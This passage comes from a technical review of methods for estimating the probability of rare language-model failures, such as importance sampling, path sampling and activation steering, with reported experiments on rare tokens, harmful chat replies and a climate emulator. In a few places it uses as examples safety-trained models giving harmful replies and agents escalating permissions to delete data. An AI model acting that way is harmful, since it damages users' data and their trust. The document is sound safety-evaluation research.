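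Transition path sampling draws the samples through a random walk over finished texts. Each step cuts the current text at a random token and generates a new ending with the reference model. For texts of fixed length, with the cut chosen uniformly, the walk accepts the new version with probability min{1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β)}. The reference probabilities cancel from this rule and from w(y), so the method works even when the interface to the reference model returns only text, as long as the interface can continue a given prefix.

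Successive texts in a walk resemble each other, so Dorman and colleagues take several precautions. They strengthen the tilt gradually, discard the first 10% of each run, and drop a tilt if independent runs give results for it that differ too much. To get confidence intervals, they resample whole runs, since treating each text as independent would make the intervals too narrow. They also repeat the calculation with half the steps to see whether the answer is still changing. None of this helps if every run has settled into the same route, because the runs would then all give the same wrong answer.

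### What each method requires

| Method | Requires | Where a route can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a trained proposal | Output probabilities under both models, and a training signal that points to the event | The training signal favours one route |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with twists | Next-token probabilities, and examples of the event to train on | Resampling discards a slow starter |
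| Multilevel splitting | A graded score, and a way to alter samples | A route scores low at an early level |
| Umbrella sampling | A graded score, and completions from chosen prefixes | The random walks never cross over |

Yang and colleagues try to avoid the need for examples. Their method changes the reference model's parameters to raise a *surrogate*, a differentiable score that correlates with the event. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate might be the probability of issuing a delete command. This would also favour deletion attempts without the permissions, but those only waste samples, because they don't meet the exact definition of the event and so count as zero in the estimate. A surrogate that left out some ways of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal would rarely sample them and their importance weights would become very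 large.

### Checks for an alignment pipeline

The most useful check is probably to collect successes from the reference model and compute their probability under the trained policy. If the reference model passes once in a thousand attempts, 20,000 draws give about 20 successes. In the puzzle, ten successes would include a "Clearly" text 98% of the time, and its weight would be about 5,000 times that of the others. The check takes one pass of the policy over each text, and it tests the direction of the divergence that training on the policy's own samples doesn't adequately test. For much rarer events, solutions from people or other models can be used instead. They may reveal a missing route, but they aren't samples from the target, so they can't give an upper bound on log Z.

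A developer can also report the policy's KL divergence next to the minimum possible for its pass rate. Calculating that minimum requires only the two pass rates. If exact samples are available, the two-sided bounds are more informative because they quantify the remaining distance to the target.

Repeating the whole procedure, including training, shows how much the estimate depends on which route a run happened to find. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the error of each repeated estimate in orders of magnitude and reporting the level that 95% of the errors stay within. The usual squared relative error penalizes large overestimates much more heavily than underestimates. An estimate of zero scores 1, while one that is 100 times too high scores 9,801, so a method that always returns zero can look better than one that is occasionally far too high. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays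 finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

Finally, some rare events have probabilities that one can calculate by other means. The chance that a given token v appears somewhere in a text equals the reference model's average of

Σ_t p(v | y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the positions up to and including v's first appearance. Every ordinary sample contributes to this average even if v never appears, so Yang and colleagues could obtain accurate values down to 10⁻⁹. A developer can run an estimator on such tokens first, hiding the known answer from it, and count how often it is wrong by more than a factor of ten.

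## What happened when these methods were run on models

To test an estimator of rare probabilities, researchers need events whose probabilities they can find another way. Most experiments on language models have therefore used short texts, small models and events such as the appearance of a particular word.

### One token and billions of random prompts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, took up the problem because a search for bad inputs can never show that none remain. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* favours methods that estimate how often a system will behave badly without first finding an input that makes it do so. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that the original idea used a "catastrophe detector" to judge each action a model proposes, and that the first experiments replaced the detector with a single token. In *Estimating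 the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small transformers prompts made of independently drawn tokens and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The model always outputs its top choice, so all the randomness is in the prompt.

The paper compared two approaches to estimating how often a model outputs a rare token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that trigger the token, while activation extrapolation doesn't need such a prompt. One version of activation extrapolation, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n ordinary prompts and records the scores it gives to all possible next tokens. According to slides for the paper, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, the method then splits each vector of scores into a part along one important direction and a remainder, pairs every such part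 with every remainder, and counts how often the target token has the highest score. Ten thousand prompts give 100 million pairs this way, but the count is accurate only if the two parts are nearly independent.

Parulekar and Liu compared these methods with adaptive multilevel splitting on the same benchmark. They used models with one, two and four layers, and 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the rarest tokens, the prompt searches often found nothing and returned zero. The pairing method never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

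The ranking depended on how they scored the estimates. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is infinite when an estimate is zero. They got around this by fitting a correction to each method's outputs, but the fit needs the true probabilities, which a user would not have. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q by

∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0. The loss is *proper*, meaning that an uncertain forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. At α = 1.5, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate about as much as a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2, it penalizes the tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as much, and a hundredfold underestimate 26 times as much as a hundredfold overestimate.

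With α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the pairing method did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. A user worried about underestimates could multiply the splitting estimates by a safety factor, but this would not fix the few that are far too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute these to a mismatch between the distribution they fitted to the network's activations and the actual distribution.

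The benchmark's reference values also have sampling error. Wu and Hilton obtained them by running the models on 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in a sample of that size, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%.

### A model that writes children's stories

Dorman and colleagues studied whole texts with a fixed prompt. Their children's-story model, TinyStories-8M, has 8 million parameters. It continued the opening "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" for 100 tokens. They measured the log-probability of each continuation and its automated readability index,

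4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to readers aged five or six, and 14 to university students. Hard-to-read text is a proxy for unwanted behaviour here because the training data contain little of it.

For each measure, direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations, or about 420 million tokens. Transition path sampling then used a similar number of tokens, with ten tilts towards high values and ten towards low ones. Each step of the walk generated only about 50 new tokens, so this second run covered about 8 million continuations.

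Direct sampling left many bins in the tails of the histogram empty. Path sampling filled them, with far narrower error bars, and reached densities orders of magnitude lower. But when Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with runs half as long, some tail bins had changed by nearly their own height. They conclude that the tail values probably have the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with more steps.

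Many of the texts with the highest readability scores were repetitive rather than difficult. In one, about a character called "Trurururu", the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. The index rises with the number of characters per word, so an extremely long word produces a very high score. The model also assigned these texts fairly high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that it falls back on simple repetition when it goes beyond its training data.

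This is a small case of over-optimization. A developer who tilted the model towards a high index, hoping for sophisticated writing, would have got repetitive text such as "rururu". The result is still useful for measurement because it shows what a high score from this model usually means. It also suggests a low-compute filter, since software can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing, whereas the index requires whole sentences.

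Limiting the reward also helped keep the sampler from getting stuck. Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15 because, without a cap, the sampler rejected nearly every change once it reached a text with both an extreme score and a high probability.

The whole analysis used around a billion tokens. Google has reported processing about 10¹⁵ tokens a month, or roughly a billion every few seconds. Cost alone would not prevent a large developer from running the same analysis on a production model.

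### Checking estimates at one in a billion

Nobody knows the true values in the far tails of the TinyStories histograms, but Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by other means, mainly whether a given token appears in a short continuation. They tested Iterative Unalignment, their method of training a proposal with a surrogate, on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

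The accuracy target was loose, requiring 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain sampling typically needed 92 million texts to meet this target, while the trained proposal needed 1,100. Training the proposal took as much computation as generating and learning from 38,400 texts. Including training, the efficiency gain was about 950-fold, or roughly 37 minutes on one GPU instead of 25 days. Across text lengths of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, the average gain for events in this probability range stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level plotted.

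Training a proposal doesn't save computing time when the event is common. In one test, the event was "the", "was" and "and" appearing in that order within ten tokens, which happens about once in 400 texts. Plain sampling met the target with 1,156 texts, and the trained proposal took about 60 times as much computing time. For sequences of this kind, training began to save time at around one in 30,000. When three tokens could appear in any order, the gains were smaller, at most 11-fold with training included, because the proposal then has to cover six orderings.

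Yang and colleagues also ran path sampling on five single-token events, with 128,000 texts for each and somewhat more computing time than their own method used:

| True probability | Path sampling: texts with the token | Path sampling: estimate | Trained proposal: texts with the token | Trained proposal: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
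| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

When the token's probability was below about 10⁻⁵, path sampling never produced it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method's small edits, which rarely reach an isolated kind of text. They also warn that chains can pass the standard convergence check without ever sampling the event.

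But the tilts in this comparison were weak. They made the first token only 1.7 times as common as under the reference model, and the second about six times as common. With tilts this weak, 128,000 texts would contain the third token only once or twice on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The comparison also used the same tilts for every event, so it shows only that path sampling failed at these settings. With stronger tilts, it might have found rarer events.

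### How much the search signal matters

Iterative Unalignment had an unusually informative training signal. For single tokens, the surrogate is the average log-probability of the target token, which training can raise directly even when the token never appears. Yang and colleagues chose informative surrogates to isolate the difficulty of learning a proposal.

A good signal wasn't enough by itself. One version of sequential Monte Carlo used the same surrogate, looked two tokens ahead and copied the most promising beginnings. On ten events rarer than one in a million, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling, because repeated copying left it with only a few distinct beginnings. It used the surrogate in place of learned twists, so the result is weak evidence about how well learned twists would work. Another method reinforced the highest-scoring texts in each batch in proportion to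 their importance weights. For one event with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the resulting proposal produced the token once in 64,000 texts.

In a further test, a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" was used for related events. The error was lowest when the event was the appearance of "connect" alone. It grew when the event also required other tokens or when other tokens could substitute for "connect". A developer who has to guess at a surrogate should therefore expect worse results than the main reported ones.

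### Harmful replies from chat models

Some researchers have worked with events closer to those that developers care about. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models that had gone through safety training. The requests included no jailbreaks, the tricks that people use to get around such training. A separate model judged the replies. This table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful reply:

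| Model | One reply, most likely tokens | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column depends heavily on the judge. If the judge flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then for 63% of requests it would flag at least one reply even if every reply were harmless. Some of the increase could therefore be judging error, but an error rate that was the same for every model could not explain the large differences between models.

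To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues built proposals by *activation steering*. They computed the difference between the network's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. To bring the proposal closer to the original model, they mixed the two models' probabilities at each token and let the original model finish the reply after a set number of tokens. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for every request.

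With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates of the probability of a harmful reply agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. At that probability, though, 10,000 ordinary replies contain one harmful reply on average, so the comparison can't distinguish a good estimate from one that is off by a factor of two or three.

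Mixing token by token also protects less well against large importance weights than the mixture of whole outputs described earlier. If the original model supplies a tenth of the probability at each token, the weight can grow by up to a factor of ten per token. Over 20 steered tokens, the upper bound is 10²⁰, compared with 10 for whole outputs. Switching back to the original model early lowers this bound by reducing the number of steered tokens.

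Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt therefore gives little idea of how often the model will reply harmfully when millions of people phrase the request in their own ways.

### From a few prompts to many

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how the chance of an unwanted behaviour varies between prompts. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They estimate this probability for a modest set of prompts, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the largest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

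The forecast relies on the highest elicitation probability rising predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and each hundredfold increase in the number of prompts raises the maximum tenfold. The worst of 10 million prompts would then have a probability of 10⁻³. Extreme prompts can account for most of the total risk, because one prompt with a probability of 1% adds more expected failures than a million prompts at 10⁻⁹.

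This works only if the test prompts resemble the prompts users will send. Jones and colleagues hope past usage will be representative for many risks, and they suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability during deployment to adjust the forecast. They had not yet added uncertainty estimates or tested the fit separately for each forecast.

A 2026 forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, notes that the pattern may reflect how harmful the prompts in a database are more than how a model's outputs vary in a single situation. Angell and colleagues combined the two kinds of method by feeding their estimates for individual prompts into a forecast of this type, and they report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new prompts.

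### Heatwaves in a climate emulator

The strongest checks on a realistic event come from outside language modelling. Subedi and colleagues tested their sequential Monte Carlo method, DireSMC, on a diffusion model that imitates a physics-based climate simulator. The diffusion model generates monthly maps of temperature, humidity, rainfall and wind for a given level of global warming. The rare events were unusually hot and dry months in the region affected by the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

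A hard threshold gives the sampler no gradient to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth weight that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. Their variance theorem covers this case. For N paths without resampling, the relative variance is at most

(1/N) · [(G / (c · P(A)))² · (1 + χ²) − 1],

where G is the model's average of the smooth weight, c is the smallest weight inside the event A, and χ² is the divergence of the ideal path distribution from the guided one. If the smoothing is narrow, G is close to P(A), and c is one half. With perfect steering, χ² can be zero, and the bound is then about 3/N however rare the event is. That is an error of 5% for 1,024 paths.

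In the experiment, they used 1,024 paths and repeated each estimate 16 times:

| Probability | Average estimate ÷ reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9× |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47× |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413× |

The error hardly changed while the probability fell by a factor of more than 200, so the speed-up grew almost entirely because plain sampling got worse. The speed-ups account for the extra computation that guidance requires, with a guided sample counted as taking seven or eight times as much as an ordinary one. The reference values came from about ten million samples. The rarest event occurred roughly 140 times among them, which gives an uncertainty of about 8%, so the 4% discrepancy in the last row could easily be sampling noise.

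The same settings also worked when Subedi and colleagues varied the amount of warming. The probability of a fixed temperature extreme rose from about one in a million with no warming to near certainty at 4 degrees, and the method tracked it across that range. At one degree or less, each run without the method recorded the event at most once in the same computing time.

These figures describe the emulator when run with 200 steps per sample. In a simpler test, the error from taking a finite number of steps was larger for rarer events. Whether the figures match how often such months occur in the real climate depends on the accuracy of the emulator and of the simulator it emulates.

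### Training on the failures a proposal finds

A proposal distribution that produces failures often can also supply examples to train against. On-policy training eventually runs out of such examples, because bad outputs become too rare to appear in its samples. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this with a method called RePULSe.

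RePULSe trains a second model, the proposal, to imitate a target distribution proportional to q(y) · exp(−r(y)/β), which is the current policy q tilted towards low reward r. The proposal minimizes KL(target ‖ proposal) so that it covers as many kinds of bad output as possible. Each training step combines an ordinary update of the policy towards high reward with another that lowers the probability of the bad outputs the proposal finds. The target changes with the policy, which keeps the search on failures that are still relatively likely.

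In a small test, the language model DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. With so few tokens, the researchers could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard RL reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe also made half as many policy updates, because both methods had the same total number of samples and it used half of its samples for the search.

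The failures that remain after this kind of training are disproportionately those the proposal never found. Estimating the remaining risk with the same proposal would make the policy look safer than it is, so a developer needs an independently built proposal for the final measurement.

### From test events to deployed agents

| Work | Event | Rarest probability | How the authors checked it | Model |
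|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | A token is the top choice after a random prompt | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion random prompts | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers |
| Dorman and colleagues | Extreme readability or log-probability | Too rare for 4 million samples to show | Direct sampling, except in the far tails | 8 million parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen tokens appear, or a profanity score passes a threshold | 10⁻⁹ | Next-token probabilities; direct sampling for profanity | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters |
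| Angell and colleagues | A judge rates a reply as harmful | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 replies per request | Five chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B |
| Subedi and colleagues | A hot and dry month | 10⁻⁵ | Ten million samples | Diffusion climate emulator |
| Zhao and colleagues (RePULSe) | A listed word in two tokens | Not an estimation test | Exact calculation | DistilGPT2 |

For language models, the rarest events in the table are also the simplest. If a developer wants to know how often an agent will delete a customer's database, no formula gives the answer from next-token probabilities, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. Yang and colleagues say that finding events that are at once realistic, rare and verifiable is a research topic in its own right.

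Length is another obstacle. The longest texts in the Iterative Unalignment tests had 50 tokens, while an agent may write 100,000 in one task. A few hundred samples are enough only if the ideal distribution's divergence from the proposal is around five nats. That is 0.1 nats per token over 50 tokens, but only 0.00005 over 100,000. If a failure depends on a few decisions, a proposal can avoid this problem by changing the model's behaviour only at those points, much as Angell and colleagues changed only the start of each reply. The developer then has to know roughly where those decisions occur.

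Some accidents happen only when the agent makes a bad decision and a server fails at the wrong moment. A proposal that changes only the agent leaves the server failure as rare as before. A simulator could make server failures more common and correct for the change, if the developer knows how often they really happen.

A judge decides which runs count as failures, and its mistakes limit how low a failure rate the estimate can reliably measure. If real failures occur once in ten million runs and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000, then 99% of the flagged probability is error. Better sampling makes this error easier to find, though it doesn't remove it, because people can read the flagged runs and use their importance weights to calculate how much of the flagged probability comes from real failures.

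A developer could begin with failures common enough to check by brute force. Measuring the rate of a one-in-10,000 failure to within 10% takes about a million runs, or $100,000 at ten cents a run.
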